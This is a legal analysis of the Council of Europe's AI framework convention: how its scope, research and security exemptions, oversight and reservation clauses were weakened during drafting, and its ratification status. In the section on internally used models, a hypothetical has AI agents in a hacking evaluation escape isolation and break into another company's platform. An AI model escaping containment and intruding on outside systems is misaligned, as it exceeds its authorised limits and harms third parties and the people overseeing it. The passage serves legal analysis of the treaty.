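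Paragraph 32 of the Explanatory Report keeps dual-use systems within the treaty insofar as they are intended for purposes other than national security. Suppose a company sells access to one general-purpose model to an intelligence agency, an army and a tax office. The state may leave the agency's use out of the treaty, and the army's use is outside it automatically, but the treaty applies to the tax office's use. The company trained the model for all three customers, so the training should stay within the treaty to the extent that it served the tax office.

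This works less well if a system starts as a purely military project and is later sold to civilian customers. The ICJ cited this possibility as a reason not to exclude the development of military systems. The treaty would cover the civilian use, but the state could argue that the system's design choices were a defence matter.

The EU's AI Act has a similar boundary. According to Finabel, it excludes only systems with exclusively military, defence or security purposes and keeps dual-use AI in scope. The Atlantic Council's *Second order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (2025) calls such boundaries "porous" at best, but its concern is that civilian rules will affect defence, for example by shaping the market. The convention's critics instead fear that governments will use security and defence to avoid civilian safeguards.

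### Research and development

Research moved from the treaty's first principle to its list of exemptions. Article 5(1) of the June 2022 draft required states to ensure that "any research, design, development and application" of AI was compatible with the core values of democratic societies. Article 5(2) also applied principles of sustainability and solidarity to research. Sweden asked why Article 5(2) mentioned research when the paragraphs after it did not.

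The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) removed both references and mentioned research only as something test environments should encourage. It still applied to the design and development of AI systems, so a company's development work was not exempt as such.

The chair first proposed the research exemption in July 2023. It would have excluded research and development from the treaty unless the systems were "tested or otherwise used" in ways that could interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In December, one option kept this wording and another would have protected any research that complied with national law. A further proposal would have stated explicitly that the treaty covered research.

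The final text narrows the July exemption to work on systems "not yet made available for use", so the treaty can cover a developer's research on a product that people already use. But it also replaces "tested or otherwise used" with "testing or similar activities", which makes it less certain that uses other than testing can bring an unreleased system back under the treaty.

The Explanatory Report records that the drafters intended to exempt research but does not explain why. The committee's mandate called for a text "conducive to innovation", and CAHAI's feasibility study had warned that rigid regulation could obstruct it, as Stoyanova recounts. There is also a practical case for the exemption, because most early experiments affect nobody outside the laboratory.

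Babická and Giacomin object that the exemption prevents an early check on whether a technology respects human rights, and that the treaty does not explain how to identify potentially harmful activities. Paragraph 34 of the Explanatory Report partly answers the first objection. Once a system is available for use, it should in principle comply with the treaty, "including in regard to [its] design and development". If a company builds a recruitment tool on discriminatory data, the state cannot ignore that flaw after release just because it arose during research. Paragraph 34 does not help if the harm happens before release or the company never releases the system.

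Under paragraph 33, exempt research is still expected to follow human rights law, national law and professional standards. The exemption also leaves in place the Parties' duty under Article 25(2) to exchange relevant information, as appropriate, about risks that arise in research. A government that learned of a dangerous result in a laboratory might therefore have to warn other Parties.

### A powerful model that stays inside the company

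Suppose a company trains a powerful model and decides not to release it, but its employees use it to write software, screen job applicants and develop the next model. Has the company "made [it] available for use"?

The convention does not define "available for use". In the ordinary meaning of the phrase, a model is available for use when employees can use it, and Article 3(3) does not mention the public or a market. The French text, "rendus disponibles à l'utilisation", is just as general. This reading also fits the treaty's aim of covering a system's whole life.

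The best argument against it is in paragraph 15 of the Explanatory Report, which lists "supply/making the systems available for use" as a stage in a system's life, separate from deployment and operation. Pairing "making available" with "supply" suggests that the developer must hand the system over to someone else.

Whether internal use counts as use also affects when a model should be tested. Article 16(2)(g) calls for testing, where appropriate, before developers make systems "available for first use". If internal use counts, testing should come before employees start working with the model. If it doesn't, a state could let a company use an untested model internally for years.

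On either reading, the treaty should apply to routine work such as screening job applicants. Article 3(3) exempts "research and development activities", and screening applicants is not research on the model that does the screening. Using the model to develop its successor is a harder case, because that work is research and development on a system nobody can use yet. The company could claim the exemption even if the older model counts as available. The treaty would then apply only if the work involved "testing or similar activities" that could interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

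Testing can also affect outsiders. Suppose the company runs a cybersecurity evaluation in which AI agents built on the unreleased model try to hack practice targets. The company intends to isolate the agents, but they get out and break into another company's online platform.

Article 3(3) would exempt the evaluation unless it had the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Breaking into an online platform can expose its users' personal data and so interfere with their privacy. The clause requires only the potential for interference, so nobody would have to prove that the agents obtained such data.

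The company could reply that it had meant to isolate the agents, so the test as planned posed no such risk. Article 3(3) does not specify whether to judge a test by the developer's plans or by what the system could do if those plans failed. The ICJ raised a similar issue in 2022, arguing that rules for systems that learn and adapt should focus on their capacity to cause harm, not on the producer's aim. That approach is better here, because a treaty that applied only after the agents had escaped could not require precautions beforehand. A test of hacking skills is also an obvious case in which failed isolation could harm outsiders.

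If the treaty applied to the evaluation, a Party would have to address the risk by whichever route it chose for private companies, but the treaty would not impose any particular safety rule on the company. Some dangerous tests would also remain exempt. For example, if agents damaged only the developer's own computers, it would be hard to show a threat to human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

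The exclusions can also overlap. If a government commissioned a similar evaluation to study cyber threats to the country, it could invoke the national security clause, Article 3(2), which applies no matter who runs the test. That clause has no exception for risky testing, so the evaluation would remain excluded even if it could harm outsiders.

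## Who checks compliance and how states can limit their commitment

The convention provides for two levels of checking. Each Party must have domestic bodies that oversee compliance, and the Parties' governments meet in a Conference of the Parties to follow how the treaty is working. The June 2022 draft had both levels too, but its international level was already weak, with no expert inspectors and no duty to report. Little of the convention's weakness at that level therefore came from later negotiations.

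| Provision | June 2022 | January 2023 | July and December 2023 | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National oversight | Independent authorities, plus "efficient procedures" for a moratorium or ban (Art. 18) | Independent authorities (Art. 29) | Independent "effective mechanisms" | Independent "effective mechanisms" (Art. 26) |
| Reports by states | None | None | None | Within two years, then periodically (Art. 24) |
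| Disputes between Parties | Negotiation, or a court or tribunal if both sides agree (Art. 22) | The same (Art. 32) | July: the same, in brackets. December: no court or tribunal named | Negotiation or other peaceful means (Art. 29) |
| Reservations | None allowed (Art. 26) | None allowed (Art. 36) | None allowed, in brackets | One, for federal states (Art. 34) |

### Oversight inside each country

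The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) required each state to have independent supervisory authorities with enough resources and properly trained staff. Their main task was to oversee the rules on risk and impact assessment. The same article required states to have procedures for imposing a moratorium or ban on an AI system. It did not expressly give that power to the supervisory authorities, so a state could have left it with a minister or a court.

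The January 2023 draft (Council of Europe, 2023) kept the national supervisory authorities but removed the ban procedures from the article on them. In July the chair replaced "national supervisory authorities" with "effective mechanisms". Japan had called all four paragraphs of the original article too ambitious, but the published papers do not show whether its objection prompted the change.

The new term lets a state divide the work among existing bodies, such as a data protection authority and an equality body. The task also widened, because the mechanisms in Article 26 oversee every obligation in the convention, including those on transparency and remedies. They must have "the necessary powers, expertise and resources" to do so.

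Oversight bodies must also work "independently and impartially". Under paragraph 142 of the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, "oversight functions embedded within particular government bodies" count as one form of independence. A unit inside an interior ministry could therefore oversee police software, provided the unit was independent enough of the officials who buy and use the software.

Article 26(2) describes the oversight mechanisms as overseeing the obligations "as given effect by the Parties". This suggests that they check whether people follow the national measures, and need not assess whether those measures satisfy the treaty. If a government deals with frontier AI developers through a voluntary code, its oversight body could report that every company follows the code without considering whether the code satisfies the treaty. Article 26(1) does not contain the phrase, so a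 stricter reading is possible.

A bracketed option in the Council of Europe's December 2023 draft would have let people complain directly to the oversight mechanisms. The final text requires only that people have a way to complain to the competent authorities, which may be different bodies.

In the EU, the AI Act's enforcement system will do most of the compliance checking. Under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), the Commission will monitor the treaty's implementation at EU level and represent the EU in the Conference of the Parties. The same institution will therefore check the EU's compliance and answer other governments' questions about it.

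### Meetings of governments and a late reporting duty

Under Article 23, the Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives, can identify problems, exchange information, consider amendments and examine the effects of declarations, including a state's choice about private companies. It can also hold public hearings and make specific recommendations on how to interpret and apply the treaty. The power to make recommendations was still in brackets in the December 2023 draft.

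These recommendations do not bind the Parties, but the Parties should take them into account in good faith, according to paragraph 132 of the Explanatory Report. A recommendation on what counts as "other appropriate measures" for companies could therefore add some of the detail that the private-sector clause lacks.

The Conference has no fixed timetable. The Secretary General convenes it when necessary, and must do so if the Committee of Ministers or a majority of the Parties asks. A single government that suspects another of ignoring the treaty therefore cannot force a meeting.

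The European Commission expects the Conference to "monitor effective implementation", but Article 23 uses the weaker word "facilitating". How much monitoring takes place will depend on the rules of procedure, which the Parties must adopt by consensus within twelve months of the treaty's entry into force. The Explanatory Report requires these rules to ensure effective follow-up. But any Party can prevent consensus by maintaining an objection, so a single Party could hold out for weaker rules.

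The number of votes the EU gets could cause an early disagreement over these rules. The Council of the European Union wants the EU to have 27 votes, one per member state, although only the EU itself is joining. A secretariat proposal in the December 2023 draft would have given the EU one vote for each member state that was also a Party, which would now leave it with no votes. The adopted text does not settle the question. If the EU cannot get 27 votes, the Commission is supposed to propose that the member states join as well.

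The Council has also told the Commission to take no position in the Conference on national security activities. The EU will therefore not use the meetings to question how another Party applies the national security exemption.

The reporting duty in Article 24 is the clearest gain at the international level. Each Party must report to the Conference within two years of becoming a Party, and periodically after that, on what it has done about AI in the public and private sectors. None of the earlier drafts contained this duty, so negotiators added it in the last three months of negotiations, as part of the compromise on companies. Ukraine named no measures in its declaration, but it will eventually have to describe some if it becomes a Party.

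Article 24 does not set an interval for later reports, require anyone to publish them, or name anyone to assess them. The Conference decides the format and process, so it could fill these gaps. States do not have to report on AI that they exempt for national security.

Another duty to share information became weaker. The first two drafts required Parties to exchange information "on a regular basis" about AI systems they assessed as risky. Article 25(2) requires them to exchange "relevant and useful information" only "as appropriate". The older wording would have been more useful for frontier AI, because governments would have had to tell each other about risky systems as well as their own policies.

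### How GREVIO checks governments

The Council of Europe has set up stronger monitoring for other treaties. Its Istanbul Convention, on violence against women and domestic violence, has both a committee of governments and an expert body called GREVIO. Article 66 of that treaty, reproduced in Lewik's *Group of experts on action against violence against women and domestic violence*, requires GREVIO's members to sit in their individual capacity and to be independent and impartial. They serve four-year terms, renewable once, and come from fields such as law enforcement, academia and women's rights organisations, according to a Council of Europe leaflet. The London School of Economics reports that GREVIO was to have 15 members once 25 states had ratified the treaty.

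An evaluation starts with a questionnaire, which the government answers in a report. The article set out in Lewik's *Procedure* also lets GREVIO receive information from other bodies, including the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights. The treaty provides for country visits if the available information is insufficient, but GREVIO's own rules require a visit in each first evaluation, according to the Council of Europe's account of the working methods.

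GREVIO then sends a draft report to the government for comment and publishes the final version with any comments. According to the Council of Europe, it can also request an urgent report and open an inquiry between evaluations if reliable information shows that action is needed to prevent a serious, massive or persistent pattern of violence.

A government could report that its regulator supervises frontier AI developers properly even if the regulator has never examined a model. Under the AI convention, other governments that suspected this could ask about it in the Conference. A body like GREVIO could visit the regulator, interview outside researchers and publish what it found.

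Unlike a court, GREVIO cannot fine a government or decide an individual's case, but its independent members investigate for themselves and publish their findings. None of the surviving drafts of the AI convention included such a body, although the Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) had called for a treaty with "mechanisms to ensure its implementation" while CAHAI was still at work.

No international body can inspect a Party, hear an individual's complaint or punish a breach of the convention. The nearest thing to a sanction is Article 23(8), which lets the Conference restrict the participation of a state that has lost its Council of Europe membership over a serious violation of the organisation's basic principles. That restriction would not depend on how the state regulates AI. At the national level, Article 26 requires oversight bodies with real powers. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first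 ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reports commentators' view that the convention lacks enforcement mechanisms, which is right internationally but goes too far for national oversight.

EU Monitor shows that the EU has accepted GREVIO's evaluation of how it implements the Istanbul Convention. But the United States, Canada and Japan have not joined that treaty, so the EU's acceptance is poor evidence that they would accept expert monitoring of AI.

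### Disputes between Parties

Under the first two drafts, a dispute between Parties could go to an arbitral tribunal, whose decision would bind them, or to the International Court of Justice. The Council of Europe's July 2023 draft kept both options in brackets, and the December draft mentioned neither. Article 29 of the adopted text requires the Parties to seek a settlement through negotiation or "any other peaceful means of their choice", including the Conference.

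This change makes little practical difference. Under the old wording, both governments would have had to agree to go to a tribunal or the Court. They can still agree to that now, and under either version a government accused of a breach can refuse. Only Parties can use the procedure, so it is not available to a person harmed by an AI system.

### The single reservation and federal states

A reservation is a statement a state makes when joining a treaty to exclude or change the effect of a provision on itself. The first two drafts prohibited all reservations. The July and December 2023 drafts put the prohibition in brackets, and a footnote stated that reservations "should in principle not be necessary" but left the question open. The December draft also had an empty article for a federal clause, marked "to be drafted".

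The adopted text of the Council of Europe's convention permits only one reservation, which a federal state can make when signing or ratifying (Article 34(1) and (2)). Under Article 33, a country that makes this reservation accepts the treaty's obligations only as far as they are consistent with the "fundamental principles" that divide power between its central government and its states or provinces. The treaty must still apply to the central government. Where the states or provinces have authority over a subject, the central government must inform them of the relevant provisions "with its favourable opinion" and encourage them to act, but they can decline.

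Without this reservation, a federal state would ordinarily be internationally responsible for its regional governments too. The Explanatory Report justifies the clause as a way to let as many states as possible join, and cites a precedent in the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention. The Dutch government's register entry for the AI convention lists no such reservation by the United States or Canada, though both can still make one when they ratify.

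US states run most policing, schools and courts. Congress cannot order the states to pass laws, though it can regulate much private business itself. With the reservation, the United States would have to apply the treaty to federal agencies but would mainly have to encourage the states to do the same. A state that let its police use unreliable face recognition would probably not put the United States in breach.

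The reservation would be a weaker excuse for doing nothing about frontier AI developers, because they sell their services across state lines and Congress has wide powers over interstate commerce. The United States would therefore still have to address the risks of their AI under the private-sector clause.

Canada has a stronger constitutional reason to use the reservation. Its provinces control much of the law on employment, health care and education, and joining a treaty does not give the federal parliament power over these subjects. If a shop in Ontario used biased recruitment software, the province would normally have to deal with it. Canada could apply the convention fully to federal departments while some provinces did very little.

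Paragraph 163 of the Explanatory Report limits the reservation to differences that result from a country's constitution or other fundamental principles, so a government cannot invoke it just because a duty is inconvenient. Japan cannot use it at all because it is not a federal state. No Party can use a reservation to remove a duty such as the one to provide remedies. But this rule constrains governments less than it might, because the national security exemption, the choice about companies and phrases such as "as appropriate" already let them adjust many duties.

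States have two other ways to limit where or how the treaty applies. Article 32 lets them specify the territories it covers, and Ukraine has excluded its Russian-occupied territory until it regains control. The Explanatory Report says a state needs a valid reason to leave out part of its territory. Article 27 lets Parties apply other agreements among themselves, including trade agreements, if they respect the convention's object and purpose. That condition was in the first two drafts, disappeared in July 2023 and returned in the final text.

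### Changing the treaty and leaving it

The rules on amendment and withdrawal have hardly changed since June 2022. Any Party, the Conference or the Committee of Ministers can propose an amendment. The Committee must approve the amendment, which takes effect 30 days after every Party has accepted it. The United States, Canada and Japan have no seat on the Committee, but any of them that became a Party could block an amendment by not accepting it.

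Paragraph 149 of the Explanatory Report says this procedure is mainly for minor procedural and technical changes, and suggests amending protocols for larger ones. Every Party must therefore agree before the text can become stricter for all of them, but a Party can loosen its own commitment on companies by filing a new declaration.

A Party can withdraw at any time, without giving a reason, by notifying the Secretary General under Article 35. The other Parties cannot refuse. The withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month notice period, so a government that gave notice on 10 March would leave on 1 July. Because the first report is due only after two years, a state could remain a Party for more than a year and leave without ever reporting.

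## Why the text became weaker: testing the explanations

Critics often blame the convention's weakness on the non-European states that helped to negotiate it, above all the United States. Stoyanova traces the view that these states diluted the treaty's safeguards to a civil society statement and press coverage. The argument has four premises:

1. The chair's June 2022 draft was strong.
2. Non-European states objected to the provisions that made it strong.
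3. The committee worked by consensus, which gave those states a veto.
4. The text then changed in the way they wanted.

Even if all four were true, the conclusion would follow only if the strong provisions would have survived without these states. The chair, the EU and several European governments had their own reasons to want a more general text, so each change needs its own explanation.

The evidence is thin because states' negotiating positions are secret. According to Stoyanova, the Parliamentary Assembly asked in 1965 for the preparatory work on Council of Europe treaties to be published, and the ministers refused. In February 2023, the CAI's chair, Thomas Schneider, told delegations that leaks of their positions were "unacceptable". The available evidence consists of one round of written comments, some EU documents, press leaks, later interviews and the order in which the drafts changed.

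### How well the premises hold

The June 2022 draft was strong on bans, companies and the right to human review, but weak on international monitoring, and its risk method was still under development. Even the bans were tentative. The chair's draft commentary, which Sweden quoted in the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), described the banned systems as "a few examples of the systems which may require particular attention". Sweden doubted that the list was final and asked how the committee would settle it.

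The non-European states took different positions. Japan thought much of the draft too ambitious. The United States wanted private companies left out but argued for including national security, which would have made the treaty broader.

These states also had no veto, since observers could not vote. They could refuse to sign, as Akin reports that four of them and the United Kingdom threatened to do. That threat could work only if the other governments wanted their signatures badly enough, and they did. Hoxtell, citing the Commission's representative, describes the EU's central aim as maximising the treaty's international relevance, even if that meant a less stringent text. Any American influence therefore depended on a European decision to accept a weaker treaty to gain more participants.

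The claim that the text changed as these states wished looks most convincing for Japan, but Japan had objected to most of the demanding provisions in the draft, so almost any softer text would match its list. The sixteen paragraphs on that list covered the bans, the common risk method, human review, the right to know about AI, the moratorium power, the safety requirements and the supervisory authorities. All of these are weaker in the adopted text or missing from it.

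Timing is a better test. The chair's next draft dropped the bans and the common method but largely kept human review, the right to know, the moratorium power, the safety requirements and the supervisory authorities. If Japan's comments drove that revision, it is odd that the chair followed them on only two of the seven subjects.

### The bans and the January 2023 draft

The bans disappeared between two of the chair's drafts, before the committee began its first reading, so delegations had not negotiated them away line by line. But the chair had received written comments by 8 September 2022, and delegations had exchanged views at a plenary later that month, so the chair knew of at least some objections.

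Like Japan, Malta objected, and Switzerland's general wish to regulate harmful effects rather than the technology is hard to reconcile with a list of banned AI practices. Türkiye, by contrast, wanted more detail on bans. The compilation probably understates European doubts because, according to Statewatch, the Commission had told EU governments to hold back. It also contains nothing from the United States, which may have raised objections orally.

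One of the closest matches between a government's comment and a later change came from Sweden, which asked why AI providers and users had to take "all necessary" measures against risks and not, for instance, "sufficient" ones. The January 2023 draft said "sufficient". A single matching word could be a coincidence, and Microsoft had also asked for softer wording, but Sweden, an EU member, is the only government known to have suggested this word.

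Switzerland had asked for specific requirements on government use of AI because public and private actors have different responsibilities. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) makes a similar distinction, with one chapter on public authorities and another on goods, facilities and services. Schneider, the committee's chair, is a Swiss ambassador, but a chair works for the whole committee, and the resemblance is not evidence of favouritism.

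The ministers' mandate of June 2022, which focused on general principles, may also explain why the bans were dropped. It has the same date as the chair's first draft, so the January text was the first the chair could write after receiving that instruction. But the mandate did not forbid bans, and CAHAI had recommended allowing for them.

The EU's unfinished AI Act is a third possible explanation. In August 2022 the European Commission's *Annex to the Recommendation for a Council Decision* (2022) proposed that the EU seek a convention "fully compatible" with the Act. The list of prohibited practices in the Commission's proposal for the Act differed from the treaty's list. For example, the Act would have banned social scoring only by or for public authorities, whereas the treaty's ban also covered companies. Keeping the treaty's list could have forced the EU to settle a question that its own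 legislators were still debating.

The overlap also mattered legally. In a statement attached to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022), the Commission argued that the whole convention might fall within the EU's exclusive competence because it could affect EU rules. The Commission would negotiate for all 27 governments on matters within that competence. But no public document shows that it asked the chair to remove the bans, and the EU's data protection supervisor called for bans that October.

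The chair's preferences also matter. Hoxtell quotes Schneider's later view that AI governance had to be "binding yet flexible" and leave potential signatories room to adapt their obligations to domestic law. The January draft, with its many references to domestic law, fits that description. But a chair who wants to attract signatories may soften a text before anyone objects, so the United States could have influenced the January draft without sending any comments. The mandate raises the same difficulty, because it called for a treaty open to non-member states. The rival explanations therefore overlap with the original claim.

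### Private companies

The United States had been pushing to narrow the treaty's scope "as of day one", according to Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down*. The January 2023 draft still covered public and private actors alike, although in fewer situations, so private lobbying had not yet removed the principle of equal coverage.

The decisive changes came after the United States presented its written opt-in proposal at the plenary that ended on 2 June 2023. Five weeks later, the Council of Europe's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023) no longer mentioned public or private actors. By December, delegations were considering options that treated companies separately. The final clause lets each state declare its approach, much as the American proposal would have.

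The rival explanations do not explain well why the treaty's coverage of companies became weaker. The mandate called for a "transversal" (cross-sector) treaty, and Euractiv contrasted this with the American position. The Commission's proposed negotiating aims included "clear rules applicable to public and private entities". The AI Act covers companies, so avoiding conflict with it was a reason for the EU to have the treaty cover them too. A framework convention can also be general and still apply to everyone.

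Treating companies differently also had European support. Hoxtell reports that participants in CAHAI's 2021 consultation already disagreed about regulating the private sector directly. The United Kingdom, a voting member, backed the United States in the negotiations, and several EU governments preferred wide participation to a broader scope. Without this support, the American position might have failed. But the proposal, the order of events, the outcome and the interviews all point to the United States as the main source of the change.

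### Individual rights and the last-minute changes

The right to human review disappeared from the text in July 2023. A month earlier, Euractiv had reported that "certain governments" wanted to turn rights into general principles and that some wanted discretion to restrict access to remedies. It did not name them. Japan had objected to human review the year before.

The choice of treaty type explains this change about as well. In November 2022, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2022/2349* still described the planned treaty as "either a convention or a framework convention". Unlike a framework convention, an ordinary convention typically gives people rights, according to Stoyanova's account of CAHAI's 2020 feasibility study. By July 2023, the treaty's title no longer had brackets around "Framework". Removing a specific right to human review was consistent with choosing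 a framework convention.

Habit is a poor explanation for the choice of a framework convention, because Stoyanova finds that such conventions are the exception among Council of Europe treaties. The feasibility study gave three reasons for choosing one: detailed obligations could be premature, rigid rules might obstruct innovation, and states would be more willing to commit to a framework. The third reason applies to reluctant governments inside and outside Europe.

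The mandate and the framework form explain why the treaty is general overall, but they explain the final changes less well. The Council of Europe's December 2023 draft still required states to create mechanisms for a moratorium, a ban or other measures, five months after the brackets around "Framework" were removed. This requirement was reduced to a duty to "assess the need" for such measures only in the last round. The safety article also took its final, weaker form in that round, although some delegations had already proposed softer wording for it by December.

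Japan had objected to both provisions in 2022, and the United States, Canada and Japan were threatening not to sign during the last round. The EU had less reason to want these changes, since the AI Act contains both prohibitions and safety requirements. But no source identifies who proposed the final wording. Delegations working to a deadline may also have settled disputes by choosing the vaguest version that everyone could accept.

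The July 2023 change from national supervisory authorities to "effective mechanisms" has a similar mix of possible causes. Japan had objected to the original article, and Switzerland had wanted states to have "as much leeway as possible" in designing national mechanisms. The EU is a less likely source of the change because the Commission had wanted the convention to recognise "competent supervisory authorities".

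### Security and research exemptions

The national security exemption does not fit the common claim. On 7 October 2022, the EU Council presidency gave governments two versions of a negotiating mandate in the Council of the European Union's *Draft Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022). Option A accepted that the convention would cover national security, while recording that national security remained each member state's sole responsibility. Option B would have excluded it, "contrary to what is provided for in the zero draft", to match the AI Act.

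EU governments were therefore considering an exclusion three months before the chair's second draft and eight months before the American proposal on companies. They had not clearly settled on it that autumn. The decision they adopted on 21 November contains Option A's sentence on national security and its clause on powers shared between the EU and its members. The detailed negotiating directives are in a separate addendum, so the decision alone does not show which option prevailed.

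Hoxtell partly explains this by noting that the Commission's position became clear only after EU governments had settled the same dispute over the AI Act by exempting national security from it. The drafts fit this sequence, since broad security exceptions first appeared in July 2023. On this issue, the EU weakened the treaty against American wishes.

The research exemption also has a largely European explanation. The chair proposed it in July 2023, and the European Commission later noted that the AI Act has a similar one. Hoxtell reports that government officials generally feared strict research rules would stifle innovation and wanted the treaty to focus on the use of AI. No public record identifies a non-European state as the source of the exemption.

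### Underdal's "law of the least ambitious program"

Arild Underdal, a Norwegian political scientist, proposed this law in a 1980 study of fisheries management in the north-east Atlantic. When a measure needs the agreement of every significant party and each party judges it only on its merits, the result goes no further than the least enthusiastic party will accept. For example, if three states would accept compulsory safety tests for ten, six and two kinds of AI system respectively, an agreement that needs all three can cover two kinds at most. The requirement that parties judge only the merits excludes deals in which the keener states win over the reluctant one with money or favours on another subject.

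The convention did not formally need everyone's agreement, since a two-thirds majority could adopt it and any state could stay out. The law applies only to the extent that European governments treated the United States, Canada and Japan as indispensable, which they largely did on the question of companies.

Among the main negotiators, the United States was the least willing to cover companies, and the EU was the least willing to cover national security. Underdal's law predicts that each would get most of what it wanted on the subject where it was more reluctant, and that is roughly what happened. The treaty is narrower than either side wanted, because the United States would have included national security and the EU would have included companies. The law therefore predicts a weaker treaty without implying that non-European states caused every loss.

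The explanation fits imperfectly for companies, because the final clause imposes a duty on every Party that the American proposal did not. The proposal may have been an opening bid, and the United States may have been willing to accept more. The least willing state also determined only the minimum, since states can choose to do more, as Norway and the EU have done.

The law is less useful for explaining what happened to the bans, the moratorium power and human review. Testing it there would require knowing how far each state was willing to go before the outcome was settled. Inferring those limits from the final text and then using them to explain that text would be circular.

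### A treaty among Council of Europe members alone

If only the 46 member states and the EU had negotiated, the treaty would probably have covered private companies by default, as the Commission wanted and as even its opt-out compromise provided. EU governments that accepted a narrower scope did so to widen participation, so they would have had less to gain from it without the United States, Canada and Japan. The United Kingdom would still have objected, but it had only one vote. Norway has since chosen to apply the chapters to companies, which suggests that the EU would have had some support from non-EU states.

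The national security exemption would probably have survived, because the negotiations would still have included its main supporters but not its most prominent opponent. It would have mattered less, though, because every state using it would still have been subject to the European Court of Human Rights.

The bans are harder to judge. Once EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, the EU could have proposed putting the Act's prohibitions into the treaty. But Hoxtell's list of ideas the EU carried over from the Act contains no bans. It includes transparency, supervised test environments and duties proportionate to risk. Malta's objection would also have remained.

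Much of the general wording would probably have stayed as well. According to CAIDP, the Parliamentary Assembly accepted that the drafters had to accommodate diverse legal traditions. The Council of Europe's own members already differ widely, and the mandate and CAHAI's case for a framework convention would have applied to them too.

A members-only treaty was never likely, however. The Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) had asked for a treaty that could be open to non-member states, as it recalled in its opinion on the final draft. The European Commission valued the convention as a way to promote trustworthy AI "beyond the Union". The EU's AI Act already covered 27 of the 46 Council of Europe members, so a members-only treaty would have made the most difference in the other 19, and governments might have put less effort into it.

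### The evidence for each change

The grades below measure evidence of non-European influence, not how much each change matters. "Strong" means a non-European state requested the change, the text then moved toward that request, and the rival explanations fit poorly. "Partial" means a non-European state objected to the earlier wording, but another explanation fits about as well. "Weak" means there is no public evidence of such a request, or the evidence suggests someone else prompted the change.

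| Change | Evidence | Reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Companies lose equal coverage | Strong | The United States proposed an opt-in before the main changes, and the EU wanted companies covered. |
| Bans disappear | Partial | Japan and Malta both objected, and the chair removed the bans before the first reading. |
| Common risk method disappears | Partial | Japan objected, but the method was still under development. |
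| Right to human review disappears | Partial | Japan objected, but the choice of a framework convention also explains the change. |
| Supervisory authorities become "mechanisms" | Partial | Japan objected, and Switzerland wanted more leeway for states. |
| Moratorium and safety duties weaken | Partial | Japan objected in 2022, but no source shows who proposed the final wording. |
| "All necessary" measures become "sufficient" | Weak | Sweden suggested the new word. |
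| National security exemption appears | Weak | The EU wanted it and the United States opposed it. |
| Defence exclusion becomes broader | Weak | The final wording follows the Council of Europe's founding treaty. |
| Research exemption appears | Weak | The chair proposed it, and the AI Act has a similar exemption. |
| Federal states may make a reservation | Weak | The United States and Canada could benefit, but no public record shows that they asked for it. |

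Only one change gets the top grade, but it affects nearly all the others, because even a stricter rule on safety or human review would not have applied to private companies in a country that chose "other appropriate measures". The partial grades are the least certain, since most rest on half a page of Japanese comments from 2022. Records of the drafting sessions between January and March 2024 could raise or lower several of them.

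## What the weaker text obtained, and treaties that stayed precise

The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom reportedly threatened to stay out of a treaty that applied to private companies. All five have signed the version that lets each state choose how to deal with those companies. The United States, the United Kingdom and Israel signed on the first day, 5 September 2024, and Canada and Japan followed on 11 February 2025. If the concessions were meant to get these governments to sign, they succeeded. But none of the five has ratified the treaty, so none has accepted its duties.

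### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

The Dutch government's register for the Council of Europe convention listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026. Fifteen are member states of the organisation, five are non-member states, and one is the EU. New signatures have become rarer, with ten on the opening day, one later in 2024, seven in 2025 and three in 2026.

Six of the eleven observer states that helped negotiate the text have not signed it: Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru. The Council of Europe members outside the EU that have not signed are Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye. Türkiye complained in 2022 that the first draft was too general, but no public evidence links that complaint to its not signing.

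The EU is the only signatory to have ratified the convention. It did so on 15 May 2026 at a meeting of the Council of Europe's ministers in Chișinău, according to the Council of Europe. The other signatories' only duty, under general treaty law, is to avoid defeating the convention's object and purpose while they decide whether to join. A government can end that duty with a letter, as the United States did in 2002 for the treaty that created the International Criminal Court.

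Negotiators lowered the threshold for entry into force from six ratifications, including four by Council of Europe member states, to five, including three by member states. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe. The convention therefore needs four more ratifications, including three by member states.

Because of the way the EU joined, its 27 countries are not expected to ratify separately. Those three will be harder to find as a result, since they will probably have to come from the 15 other members that have signed. If the fifth ratification arrived on 10 January 2027, the convention would enter into force on 1 May.

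Some web pages wrongly report that the treaty is already in force. Werner (2024), in *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, added an August 2025 update saying that the treaty had passed its ratification threshold and would take effect that November. The update lists the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the states that had ratified. None of the three has ratified, and France has not signed in its own name.

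### What the signatories have done since

The European Parliament approved the treaty by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Despite the headline, the EU had already signed in 2024, and the vote cleared the way for ratification. The decision was fairly easy because the AI Act already sets a higher standard inside the EU, as European Interest also notes.

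The British record is the fullest. When the United Kingdom signed, the Law Gazette called the signing the government's first step towards regulating AI. The government said ratification would lead it to enhance "existing laws and measures". Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, has since asked ministers at least twice when the UK will ratify. In the first exchange, on 3 February 2026, the minister listed the international forums in which Britain was active but gave no date (Parallel Parliament, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026).

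On 23 June, a second minister also gave no date, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). She replied that the convention "is flexible and does not create new human rights obligations". She added that states have broad discretion over how to implement it, and that Britain's sector-by-sector regulation is one acceptable way.

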